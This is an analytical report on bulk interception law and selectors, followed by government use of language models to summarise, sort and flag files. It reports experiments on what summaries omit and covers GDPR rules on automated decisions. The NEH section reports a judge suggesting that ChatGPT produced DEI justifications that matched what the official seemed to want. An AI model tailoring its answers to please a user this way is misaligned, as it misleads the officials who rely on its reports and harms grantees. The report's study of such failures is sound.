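The global internet is connected by about 100,000 "bearers", which are channels within fibre-optic cables. GCHQ tapped the bearers most likely to carry foreign communications of interest. The internet splits each message into packets that can travel by different routes, so an agency may intercept only part of a message, or none of it.

GCHQ ran two main processing systems:

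| Step | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing links | A very small percentage of bearers | A smaller subset of the same bearers |
| Filtering | Keeps messages that match a selector for a known target and discards the rest | Discards the material least likely to be useful, then runs complex queries on what remains |
| Ranking | Analysts sort the matches by likely intelligence value | The queries produce an index of the most promising items |
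| Reading | Analysts open a very small proportion of the matches | Analysts may open only items on the index |

The court's summary gives no numbers beyond the 100,000 bearers, so it is impossible to work out what share of messages survived each step.

The first system used what the court calls strong selectors, which belong to a particular person or organisation. A complex query combines several features and can find people the agency has never heard of. Suppose an agency is looking for an arms dealer's network. A search for the dealer's email address returns 60 messages, all to or from the dealer. A query for messages in a certain language, from a certain region, with a certain kind of encrypted attachment returns 5,000 messages from 2,000 people. If ten of those people work with the dealer, the query has found them along with 1,990 others. If analysts have time to open only 100 of the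 messages, the ranking of the results largely determines whose messages they read.

The court described lists, rules and queries in the two systems but did not mention machine learning. Access Now, a digital rights group that intervened in the case, argued that machine learning had made large collections of data more invasive because algorithms can draw inferences from them. This concern is reasonable, but it is not evidence of how GCHQ filtered messages.

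### Four stages of increasing intrusion

On 25 May 2021 the court's Grand Chamber, its most senior panel, ruled on bulk interception in Britain and Sweden. The cases came from campaign groups, journalists and others who thought the agencies might have intercepted their communications. The British government would neither confirm nor deny the interception programme that Snowden had described.

The court divided bulk interception into four stages:

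1. The agency intercepts communications and keeps them for an initial period, perhaps discarding types of traffic unlikely to be useful.
2. Software, mostly automatically, applies selectors and queries to what the agency has kept.
3. An analyst examines the selected material for the first time.
4. The agency keeps the results and uses them, for example in a report or by sharing them with another country.

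Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the basis of the SyRI ruling, also protects correspondence, and it applies at every stage of interception. In the court's view, intercepting a message and immediately discarding it is not a particularly significant interference. But the intrusion grows as the agency stores the message, singles it out and has someone read it, because each step focuses more closely on particular people and reveals more about them. Safeguards are most needed when an analyst examines the content or studies information about a particular person.

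The court applied the same reasoning to communications data, such as who contacted whom, when and from where. An agency may learn nothing from an encrypted message but still learn the sender's location and social circle from the data around it. Collecting such data in bulk is therefore not necessarily less intrusive than collecting content.

The court accepted that countries may use bulk interception against serious external threats. It did not require reasonable suspicion of a particular person, because bulk interception is often used to discover unknown threats, but it did require "end-to-end safeguards". A body independent of the government, though not necessarily a court, must authorise the operation at the start, knowing its purpose and the links it is likely to tap. The agency must assess at each stage whether its actions are necessary and proportionate, and independent supervisors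 must be able to check this. Anyone who suspects interception must have an effective remedy, which need not depend on the agency telling people that it has intercepted their communications.

### Who has to approve a selector

Selectors were one of the main points of dispute. Britain and the Netherlands argued that requiring warrants to explain or justify them would seriously restrict bulk interception. The British tribunal that first heard some of the complaints had called this "entirely unrealistic". The European Court of Human Rights accepted that an agency could not list every selector, since it uses a great many and needs to change them. But the Court held that the independent body must at least approve the types or categories of selectors, because they determine which messages an analyst may examine.

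Strong selectors linked to identifiable people need stronger safeguards. The agency must record why each selector is necessary and proportionate, and someone must check that justification separately and objectively before the agency uses the selector. The check can be internal to the agency.

The court was stricter about journalists. It also found that the British system violated their right to protect their sources (Voorhoof, 2021). It required a judge or another independent body to approve a strong selector connected to a journalist beforehand, and compared deliberately using one to searching the journalist's home or workplace.

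Britain failed on all three main points. A government minister issued the warrants, the applications did not have to mention categories of selectors, and nobody had to approve personal selectors in advance. A GCHQ analyst who added a selector had to choose a reason from a drop-down menu and type an explanation. An independent commissioner could inspect these records and in 2016 was impressed by their quality, but the inspection came too late to stop a bad selector from being used. The ruling concerned an older law. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a judicial commissioner must approve bulk interception warrants.

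Sweden did better on selectors, because a special court approved categories of them in advance. In *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found shortcomings at other stages. Swedish law had no clear rule on destroying intercepted material that contained no personal data, and did not require the agency to consider people's privacy before sending intelligence abroad. The inspectorate that supervised the agency also helped run the system, and people who complained did not receive reasoned decisions.

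### The votes and the dissents

The European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that British bulk interception had violated Article 8, according to its press release *UK surveillance regime* (2021). It ruled against Sweden by 15 votes to 2, according to its *Insufficient safeguards in bulk signals-intelligence gathering risked arbitrariness and abuse* (2021).

The judges disagreed more about intelligence from abroad. By 12 votes to 5, they found no violation of Article 8 in the way Britain requested intercepted material from foreign agencies. Lemmens, Vehabović and colleagues (2021) dissented only on this issue, in *Joint Partly Dissenting Opinion of Judges Lemmens, Vehabović, Ranzoni and Bošnjak*. They wanted similar safeguards for material Britain requests and material it intercepts itself. Otherwise, an agency could obtain through a partner what it would need independent approval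 to collect.

The fifth dissenter, Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, objected to the whole approach and wrote that the court had opened the gates to an electronic "Big Brother" in Europe. Verfassungsblog's *Big Brother’s Little, More Dangerous Brother* (2021) also argues that the judgments normalise mass surveillance more than they protect privacy. The criticism has some force, because the court approved the practice in principle and let agencies check most personal selectors internally. But governments had argued for fewer conditions, and the ruling gives people specific rules to enforce.

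### The American selectors in Germany

Internal checks had already worked badly in Germany when the selectors came from a foreign partner. At Bad Aibling in Bavaria, the German foreign intelligence service (BND) searched intercepted traffic using millions of selectors supplied by the US National Security Agency (NSA). The BND's software looked for signs that a selector belonged to a German, such as the country code +49 or an email address ending in .de. This was a poor test of whom the NSA was targeting. A German can use a foreign email address, and the filter was not designed to protect other Europeans. Some selectors were technical strings that meant little to BND staff without an explanation from the Americans.

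After Snowden's leaks, BND staff checked selectors more closely and found some aimed at European governments. The public learned of this in April 2015. The German government appointed a former federal judge, Kurt Graulich, to examine a list of roughly 40,000 selectors that the BND had rejected over the years, some only after using them. Graulich concluded that the NSA had broken its agreement with Germany. The list could not show how many improper selectors the BND had missed. The government refused to show the list to the parliamentary committee investigating the affair, and in 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the refusal. Parliament's intelligence oversight panel found that the BND's own selectors had also targeted European allies.

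On 19 May 2020, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a challenge by journalists and press freedom campaigners to the law governing the BND's foreign surveillance. It held that the German constitution protects the privacy of foreigners' communications abroad, and that the law failed to protect it adequately. The court allowed bulk interception, as the European court did a year later, but required limits on the purposes of surveillance, protection for journalists and lawyers, and continuous independent oversight. If the BND uses a partner's search terms, it must check both the terms and the resulting material. The court gave the legislature until the end of 2021 to change the law.

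### How the United States chooses its targets

The NSA also targets foreigners under Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The government picks a foreigner it reasonably believes to be abroad, then requires American communications companies to help collect messages linked to a selector, meaning that person's email address or phone number. Because collection starts with a selector, US officials say that Section 702 does not permit bulk collection. But it still raises the question of who should approve selectors.

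The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the programme for up to a year at a time, as the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains. The court reviews the categories of intelligence the government wants and the procedures for collecting it, but the agencies choose the targets. They must decide on each selector separately and explain in writing why it meets the rules, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). The Justice Department later reviews every NSA targeting decision.

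The court sometimes refuses approval. In February 2025 it rejected a plan to use Section 702 against drug trafficking because the NSA's and CIA's rules lacked a strict enough standard for information about Americans. It approved an amended version in April.

The government publishes more numbers than Britain does:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated Section 702 targets | 268,590 | 291,824 | 349,823 |
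| Search terms for Americans, used or approved by the NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center | 3,755 | 7,845 | 7,724 |
| Search terms for Americans, used by the FBI (years ending in November) | 57,094 | 5,518 | 7,413 |

A target can be a person or a group. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence counts each selector as a separate target unless it knows that several belong to the same user, so the true number of targets may be lower than its count. But the count leaves out everyone who communicates with a target, including Americans.

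The other two rows of the table describe a second round of selection. Once the agencies have collected a target's messages, they can search them for an American's name, phone number or email address without a warrant. The FBI can search only a small part of the collection, covering about 3% of targets in 2025. It may overcount searches for Americans, because if one term in a batch of 50 relates to an American, it counts all 50. Staff need approval from a supervisor or lawyer before searching for an American.

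Some searches may help the person concerned. The FBI estimated that it used 786 of the search terms in 2025 mainly to protect the American in question, for example a possible victim of a cyberattack. A search can also show that someone has been confused with a suspect of the same name. But 3,934 of the terms related to a target or subject of an FBI investigation, which is a good reason to ask whether a judge should approve them.

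### The lapse of Section 702 in 2026

Congress let Section 702 expire on 12 June 2026, but collection continues. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), existing court orders stay in force until they expire, and companies must still comply with them. Lawmakers said that in March the court had approved another year of surveillance. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, gives 17 March 2027 as the last day.

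After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The intelligence agencies had an estimated 606 targets under such orders in 2025, compared with almost 350,000 under Section 702. The government would probably have to drop most of its current targets, because it could not process so many applications and many of the targets might not meet the standard.

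The intelligence chiefs and the attorney general asked Congress in November to restore Section 702 of FISA. The government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. Leading Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew it before the new Congress takes office. Senator Ron Wyden and civil liberties groups oppose renewal without major changes, above all a warrant requirement for searches about Americans. As of 18 November, negotiators had not settled whether to include the renewal in the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Even with a warrant requirement, the agencies would choose which foreigners to target without a judge approving each one.

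### Whether filtering or choosing the selector is the real intrusion

The British government told the European court that the only meaningful interference occurs when an agency selects a message for examination. This argument is persuasive when software compares a message with a list and deletes the message moments later, because nobody learns anything about the sender and the agency cannot go back to the message.

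The argument that interception does little harm to privacy if no analyst reads the message is much less persuasive if the agency keeps the message. A stored message that matches no selector now may match one that an analyst adds later. Software can also map a person's contacts without anyone reading the messages. Because people do not know which messages an agency will keep, they may avoid sensitive subjects even if no analyst would have read their messages. The UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression raised this concern in the British case.

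The opposing view, that choosing the selector is itself the decision to put someone under surveillance, is largely right for strong selectors. An analyst who enters a journalist's email address has chosen whom to watch, and the later steps only determine how much of the journalist's correspondence someone reads. The choice of which links to intercept still matters, because the selector will match nothing if the messages travel over other links.

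An analyst who writes a complex query decides what kind of behaviour is suspicious without yet choosing a particular person, much as officials do when they write criteria for screening air passengers. The ranking of the results and the analysts who open them then determine whose messages get read. Approving the query in advance is therefore not enough. Someone also needs to check how many people it picked out and how many of them were of interest.

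Governments are right that judges would struggle to approve every selector. If judges spent only five minutes examining the evidence for each of the 349,823 Section 702 targets, they would need about 29,000 hours, or a year of full-time work by 18 judges. It would be more practical for judges to approve the most sensitive selectors and for independent inspectors to check a random sample of the rest. The sample would show how often analysts target people without good reason, but not which important messages the selectors missed, because a system like GCHQ's has already discarded them.

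## Language models that summarise and sort what officials read

Some government officials have begun to read text written by a large language model in place of original documents. Such a model learns patterns from vast amounts of text and writes responses to instructions, called prompts. Public bodies have used these models to shorten long files, sort thousands of letters by the arguments they make, and mark contracts for cancellation.

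A summary is a selection of the information in a case. Suppose a model condenses a 50-page asylum interview from about 15,000 words to 600. It drops 96% of the text, mostly with good reason, since interviews contain a lot of repetition and routine questions. But if it also drops the one sentence on page 37 where the applicant mentioned an arrest, an official who relies on the summary has no reason to turn to that page.

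### Which errors a reader can notice

Suppose the sentence on page 37 was "I think the men who arrested me were soldiers." A model could mishandle it in several ways:

| Error | What the official sees | How the official could find the error |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | No mention of an arrest | Read the whole transcript |
| Distortion | "Soldiers arrested the applicant" | Look up the passage |
| Invention | "Soldiers arrested the applicant twice" | Look for a second arrest and fail to find one |
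| Mis-sorting | A claim filed under "economic reasons" | Open files in that category |

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, explain that omissions are hard to verify because they leave nothing in the summary to inspect. An official can check a doubtful statement in a minute, but checking for omissions means doing the reading that the summary was supposed to save. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), which covers AI answers to questions about research papers, similarly reports that readers can catch incorrect statements by checking citations, but that some omissions left an answer plausible but useless in practice.

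Omissions also seem to be the more common error in medicine. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI summaries of patient records in which clinicians found 46 omissions and five cases of invented information. The gap was narrower in another study it cites, where 47% of GPT-4's summaries of emergency department visits contained omissions and 42% contained invented information.

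### Summaries of asylum interviews

In two eight-week trials in 2024, Britain's Home Office tested a tool that summarises asylum interviews. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), caseworkers with the tool logged 334 cases and a comparison group logged 95. Those with summaries took 23 minutes less on average to read the transcripts, a 32% reduction, which implies a fall from about 72 minutes to 49. Quality checks on a sample of decisions gave similar results for both groups.

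However, specialists had first read every summary and withdrawn the 9% that were inaccurate or missing information. The trial therefore can't show whether caseworkers would have noticed these problems themselves, and the 23 minutes does not include the specialists' time.

Caseworkers had mixed views of the summaries that remained. In a survey after the first trial, 77% said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% said it gave the right amount of information, and 23% were not fully confident in it. Only 26 people replied, so 23% is about six people. Some caseworkers said they saved little time because the summaries did not show where in the transcript each point came from. The designers had left these references out to keep the trial simple.

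The government says the tool cannot decide a claim. In *Asylum*, a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, Norris (2026) calls it an aid to casework, much as the Home Office had defended its visa streaming tool. EIN reports that a legal opinion for the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, disagrees, arguing that the tool filters the evidence because it creates new text for the decision-maker instead of indexing the original.

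Which description is right depends on whether caseworkers still read the whole transcript. If they do, the summary cannot hide anything from them, but it also saves less time. If they skip parts, the model has selected some of the evidence for them. Caseworkers in the trial said the summaries had not influenced their decisions, but they could not have known how a sentence they never saw would have affected them. The opinion describes the Home Office as already using the tool, but a 2026 ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* page says the department has not yet introduced it in its operations.

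### Sorting responses to a public consultation

The British government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some draw more than 100,000 responses. Its AI team built a tool called Consult to sort the responses. The tool first went live on a Scottish consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. The Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures* reports responses from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations.

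*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes how software read all the answers to each question and proposed a list of themes. Four officials revised and approved the list. A language model then matched each answer to one or more themes, and six officials checked every match and corrected those they disagreed with.

The evaluation scored Consult against the corrected labels with a measure called F1, which combines the share of correct themes that the tool found and the share of its chosen themes that were correct:

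F1 = 2 / (1/found + 1/correct)

If the official chose themes A and C and Consult chose only A, Consult found half the official's themes, and its one choice was correct. Its score for that answer is 2 / (1/0.5 + 1/1), or 0.67. The average score was 0.76, and officials left 60% of the answers unchanged. In an earlier test, two human reviewers scored 0.81 against each other and agreed exactly on 62% of answers.

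Those figures, which suggest that Consult is almost as consistent as a second person, overstate its consistency because the officials saw its labels before choosing their own. They took a median of 23 seconds per answer, and some will have accepted a label that they would not have chosen unprompted. A fair test would have officials label a sample without seeing the tool's choices.

The corrections show what the tool tended to miss. Officials added a theme 1,671 times and removed one 763 times. They used the label "Other", which meant a reason not on the list, 793 times, while Consult used it 47 times. In about a third of the cases where officials added "Other", they also removed "No reason given". In those cases, the tool had recorded people as giving no reason when they had given one that did not fit the list.

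Consult had first generated a longer list of themes, which officials later felt had covered most of these arguments, and then condensed it. Officials had also used "Other" for answers that were merely negative, and sometimes by mistake.

Makinson and colleagues say that the errors hardly affected the ranking of themes, which they consider more important than exact counts. Themes moved only about one place on average. But on the question the paper uses as an illustration, Consult ranked theme A first with 318 mentions and theme B second with 277, while the officials' corrections put B first with 329 and A second with 250. A minister who asked for the public's main argument would have got a different answer from each ranking. Rankings are also of little use for finding a rare argument, such as a legal flaw that only one respondent noticed.

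The tool still had benefits. Officials said it saved a lot of time and left them more time to work out what the responses meant. They also thought that themes drawn from the responses reduced their own bias. They would have liked to check only a share of the answers. Checking 100,000 answers at 23 seconds each would take about 640 hours.

### Contracts judged by their first few pages

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump created in 2025 to cut federal spending, used a language model with far less care. In March 2025 one of its engineers, Sahil Lavingia, wrote a tool to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel, and finished the first version on his second day in the job. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, obtained the code and found that the tool had marked more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable", Lavingia's word for cancellable.

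The tool gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each document. That is about 2,500 words, or an eighth of a 40-page contract with 500 words per page. Lavingia said he had to use an older OpenAI model that the department was already paying for. The cut-off probably changed the results. The model was prompted to flag contracts connected with diversity programmes but flagged very few, and procurement experts told ProPublica that such details seldom appear in the first pages.

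The model also gave about 1,100 contracts a false value of $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. Lavingia said staff later corrected those errors, which they could do because the true values were in public databases.

Missing information counted against a contract. For one document, the model filled in every field as "not found" and still marked the contract for cancellation, citing a lack of evidence of essential medical work. The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. A more careful design would have sent any document with empty fields to a person. ProPublica found that the only instructions added in response to past errors addressed contracts the model had failed to flag.

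Lavingia gave department staff a list with the flagged contracts at the top. He told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." The department says contracting experts and senior staff review each contract several times before cancelling it. ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the department had cancelled, but staff might have cancelled some of those anyway. Democrats on a Senate committee later counted 655 cancellations in all and found significant errors in the department's own lists, ProPublica reported. Without a reliable list, outsiders cannot work out how often a flag led to a cancellation.

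After Lavingia published his code, contractors asked him how to keep their contracts off the list. People who know that a document will go through software first may start writing it to suit the software.

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

DOGE also used a chatbot when it cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) in April 2025. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the federal judge Colleen McMahon (2026) described how it did this.

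NEH staff had already rated grants by how closely they related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and other subjects the new administration opposed. Justin Fox of DOGE wanted more grants to cancel, so he turned to those staff had rated "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and give a reason in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and neither he nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

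ChatGPT classed a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes as related to DEI. It did the same for a project to digitise old books with movable flaps, on the grounds that this promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts". McMahon suggested that ChatGPT may have produced such reasons because they matched what Fox seemed to want. The question also made a yes likely, because almost any work on history or culture relates to diversity in some way.

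Michael McDonald, the acting head of NEH, received the resulting lists without knowing that ChatGPT had written the reasons. He asked DOGE to spare grants whose listed reasons made clear that they had nothing to do with DEI. Fox and Cavanaugh refused. About 1,477 grants were listed for cancellation, and only about 40 from the previous administration survived.

So DOGE did use ChatGPT in choosing grants, and McMahon counts the chatbot's answers among the means of selection. But if a grant could be cut even after a "no", the chatbot probably did more to supply reasons than to determine which grants survived.

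McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. None of these grounds generally prohibits sorting grants with a chatbot. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, her order of 7 May 2026 permanently barred the government from enforcing the cancellations.

The court learned about ChatGPT only because the grantees sued. The government first produced 27 documents as the complete record of its decision, and none of them mentioned keyword searches or AI. It handed over about 3,700 more after McMahon ordered it to complete the record.

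### Experiments on what summaries lose

Nobody published a comparison of a large set of summaries from these deployments with the originals, but researchers have made such comparisons in experiments. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They counted a conclusion as broad if it applied to people in general instead of those studied, described a past result in the present tense, or recommended an action.

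One abstract reported that the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary generated by Llama 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option". It left out the 26-week period and added a claim about safety.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion. The table shows how many summaries of the same abstracts had one, first when the prompt was a simple request and then when it included an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

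| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made most of the models worse. Summaries by the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. In a separate test on full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in summaries by medical experts.

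These figures probably overstate how many summaries would mislead someone. Changing "did not increase" to "does not increase" in a finding about coffee and abnormal heartbeats counts as broadening the conclusion, though few readers would act differently. Peters and Chin-Yee also did not judge whether the broader claims were justified. The models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may behave differently. But models tested at the same time differed widely, so an agency has good reason to test the one it plans to use.

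Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, looked for gender differences that a reader could not detect from a single summary. He took 617 descriptions of older people's needs from a London council's records, made otherwise identical male and female versions of each, and had four models summarise both. Journalists had tested Rotterdam's welfare model in a similar way.

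A 2024 version of Google's Gemma used about 5% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms for men than for women. In one pair of summaries, the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications". Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women. Two older models, BART and T5, showed some differences.

The differences in Gemma's summaries came mainly from leaving out women's conditions rather than inventing conditions for men. Across all four models, Rickman found only 18 invented medical terms in about 1.6 million checks. He did not test whether care managers would give the women less help. Some probably would, because councils allocate care by need and a manager may have little information besides the summary before meeting the person.

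Newer models still omit information. Lin and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarise 25 hospital stays, then used software to list up to ten possible omissions from each summary. They counted an omission if at least one of two doctors confirmed it as clinically meaningful, and found an average of 5.6 per summary. Requiring both doctors to agree would have lowered that number, but the software may have missed some omissions.

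### Finding what a summary left out

An agency might ask a second model to check the first one's work. Fox, Markham and colleagues tested this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), using 500 pairs of medical notes, each made up of a sound note and a copy with one planted error. When the error was an added or altered fact, the checking models scored the flawed copy lower in 79% to 94% of pairs. When the error was a missing fact, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, and guessing would achieve 50%.

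People may do better at catching omissions. Fox and colleagues cite another study in which doctors caught omissions in notes about as often as outright errors.

The models improved when they first listed the facts in the original conversation and then looked for each one in the note. The most sensitive version detected 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. If 90 of an agency's 1,000 summaries lacked an important fact, a check with those rates would find 33 of the 90 and wrongly flag about 56 others. This would be useful as a first pass, but 57 faulty summaries would still reach officials.

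In another approach, Karkehabadi and colleagues changed a fact in the original text and measured whether the model became less likely to produce the existing summary, as it should if the summary contains that fact. In tests on meeting summaries with four open-weight models, the method did only a little better than chance once they allowed for harmless rewording.

An agency can also have people read a random sample of what the model discarded. An official who reads five random pages of a 50-page transcript has a 10% chance of reading the one page with the sentence the model left out. This does little for an individual applicant. But if 90 of 1,000 files each have one such omission, checking every file this way will find about nine, and dividing by 10%, as with random tax audits, gives an estimate of 90. For Consult, officials could read a random sample of the answers labelled "No reason given"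 and count how many contained a reason.

Staff can test the system before anyone relies on it by planting known items. In a consultation, they could mix 50 invented responses that make an unusual argument in with the real ones, check how many the tool recognised, and remove them before counting the results. If it recognised all 50, its true miss rate for arguments of that kind would probably be below 6%. The result would not apply to arguments the staff had not thought of.

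Linking each statement to its source makes distortions and inventions easier to catch, and officials who check the sources can still save time. The Home Office tested a tool that searches its policy notes on asylum seekers' home countries. The tool gave references, and caseworkers had to open the full note, but they still saved an average of 37 minutes per case.

Such links cannot reveal an omission, because a missing fact has no statement to link from. Marking the passages in the original that the summary does not cover would help more. Lin and colleagues' software does something similar. It learned from doctors' past summaries which sentences they tend to include, and it flags important ones missing from the AI summary, at a cost of 3 to 13 cents per summary. It would be less likely to flag something that doctors habitually leave out.

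## Whether European law treats a selection score as a decision

Authorities usually defend selection software, and now tools that summarise files, by saying that an official makes the decision. This defence matters legally in the EU because Article 22 of the GDPR restricts some automated decisions. If a selection score counts as one, an authority normally needs a law that permits it and protects the people affected.

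### The three conditions of Article 22

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, the decision is based solely on automated processing (which includes profiling), and it has legal effects on a person or affects them "similarly significantly". A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or duties, for example by refusing them a benefit. According to guidelines from EU data protection regulators, other effects are significant if they can greatly influence someone's circumstances or choices, last a long time, or lead to exclusion or discrimination.

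A decision is not solely automated if a person with the power and competence to change it considers the case and weighs other factors. An official who always follows the software's recommendation does not meet this standard.

Article 22 is worded as a right but works as a ban, so it applies even if nobody objects. The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises the decision and provides safeguards. Public authorities mostly need the last exception. According to the GDPR's preamble, such laws may authorise decisions made to prevent fraud and tax evasion. The safeguards must at least let people ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

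### The SCHUFA ruling

The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2023), which concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her her score and roughly explained how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that its clients made the actual decisions.

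The Court held in December 2023 that the score itself could be the decision. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. SCHUFA produced the score by profiling, which met the second condition. The score met the third because banks almost always refused a loan when it was too low.

The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If the score were only a preparatory step and the bank's refusal the only decision, the rules on automated decisions would not require SCHUFA to explain its scoring. They might require the bank to explain it, but the bank generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, so a rejected borrower could get an explanation from neither.

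### A score that only sends a file to an official

It is less clear whether the ruling covers a score that leads only to a check. Suppose a benefits office sends its 100 highest-scoring claims to officials, who check them and reduce the benefit in 30 cases. If the relevant decision is the reduction, it was not solely automated, because officials made it after looking at the evidence. If the relevant decision is the choice of whom to check, the software made it alone, and Article 22 applies as long as being checked significantly affects the person.

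The Court's concern about a gap is weaker here because the office that calculates the score usually also decides the claim and can explain both. But a gap can still arise when one authority passes a score to another, or when officials cannot see what produced the score.

### The Dutch State's lawyers

The fullest debate on this question took place in the Netherlands. Dutch law has a general exception that lets public authorities make automated decisions, but it does not cover decisions based on profiling. Çapkurt (2025) writes in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG* that those decisions need a specific law, and that no sector had one. So if selection by risk profile fell under Article 22, authorities across the country were breaking the law.

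The finance ministry asked the State's counsel, the law firm Pels Rijcken, about the software that chooses tax returns and benefit applications for a manual check. The ministry supplied ten sample selection rules, and the firm concluded in *Advies over geautomatiseerde selectietechniek* (2024) that eight of them were profiling. The table shows some of the rules.

| Reason for selecting a return | Profiling? | Why |
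|---|---|---|
| High deductions compared with income | Yes | Experience suggests such returns may be wrong |
| First year of deducting mortgage interest | Yes | People often make mistakes the first time |
| Past corrections, fines or late payment, a PO box address, or many people registered at one address | Yes | The rule predicts reliability from past behaviour and circumstances |
| Deduction above the legal maximum for the taxpayer's age | No | The rule applies a legal limit |
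| Credit for young disabled people, with no matching entitlement on record | No | The rule checks a fact |

A handwritten rule therefore counts as profiling, even without machine learning, if it uses what is known about a group to predict whether one of its members has made a mistake.

In March 2024, the law firm Pels Rijcken advised that selection very probably affected people significantly. It relied partly on two 2023 rulings by the Amsterdam Court of Appeal about drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Ola gave its drivers a fraud score and used it to decide whether to take further measures. The court held that the score affected drivers significantly, even though it was for internal use and Ola had eventually classed the drivers in the case as "not suspicious". In both cases the court considered what a score might eventually lead to.

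A taxpayer who is checked must by law answer questions, may wait longer for an assessment, and is more likely to have errors discovered. One check may also lead to more checks in later years. The lawyers added that a check could affect vulnerable groups more than others.

They considered two counterarguments. The first was that being selected does not change how much tax someone owes. They accepted this as technically correct, but replied that a manual check makes it more likely that an official will find irregularities. The second was that the authority may check anyone, so nobody can complain about being chosen. They replied that using a legal power selectively can itself have a significant effect. They stressed that their answer was uncertain because no court had ruled on a case like this one.

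### The data protection authority's answer

The ministry then asked the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, which replied in October 2024 with *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten*. The authority agreed with much of the lawyers' reasoning. It held that every choice a system makes is a "decision" if it has consequences for an individual. It also pointed out that when software marks 1% of applications as risky, it also profiles the other 99% as low-risk.

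The authority disagreed about the effect of a check, holding that an ordinary, foreseeable check does not normally affect someone significantly, even if it takes time, delays the assessment or involves a full examination of a business's books. It took the same view of a greater chance that an official will find a mistake, because anyone who applies for money or files a return can expect to be checked.

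Other consequences can also be significant, such as sharing a risk label with other authorities, keeping it for so long that it continues to count against someone, or repeatedly carrying out intrusive investigations based on a single automated selection. In the SyRI judgment, the court had likewise treated the storage and sharing of risk reports as significant. An unannounced home visit would also be more than an ordinary check if the software alone triggered it.

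Repeated selection can turn a small burden into a large one. Suppose a tax office checks 2% of returns each year at random. A taxpayer has about a 10% chance of at least one check in five years. If being selected once automatically led to selection in each of the next four years, a selected taxpayer would face five checks in a row. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens said that authorities should change or scrap rules that have this kind of effect.

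It concluded that an authority may use automated risk selection without a specific law if it meets five conditions:

1. It has investigated the risk of discrimination and dealt with it.
2. It checks periodically whether discrimination is happening anyway.
3. Being selected has consequences for a person only after meaningful human intervention.
4. Being selected does not automatically have other significant effects.
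5. The person can learn enough about the selection.

To meet the last condition, an authority must in principle give the reason for the selection by the time it announces its final decision. Before then, it can hold back details that would seriously undermine the check.

In the authority's view, human intervention is meaningful only if the official can judge whether the selection was justified in that case. The official must know how the selection rule or algorithm works and how it influences the final decision. If nobody can properly test the criteria, as with the weights in a neural network, the rule may not be used, because a person could not show in court that it discriminated.

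This standard is stricter than the one the same regulator seems to have applied to the childcare benefits model in 2020. The regulator then accepted manual checks as human review, but those checks would probably not have been meaningful under the 2024 advice, because officials did not know what had produced a high score.

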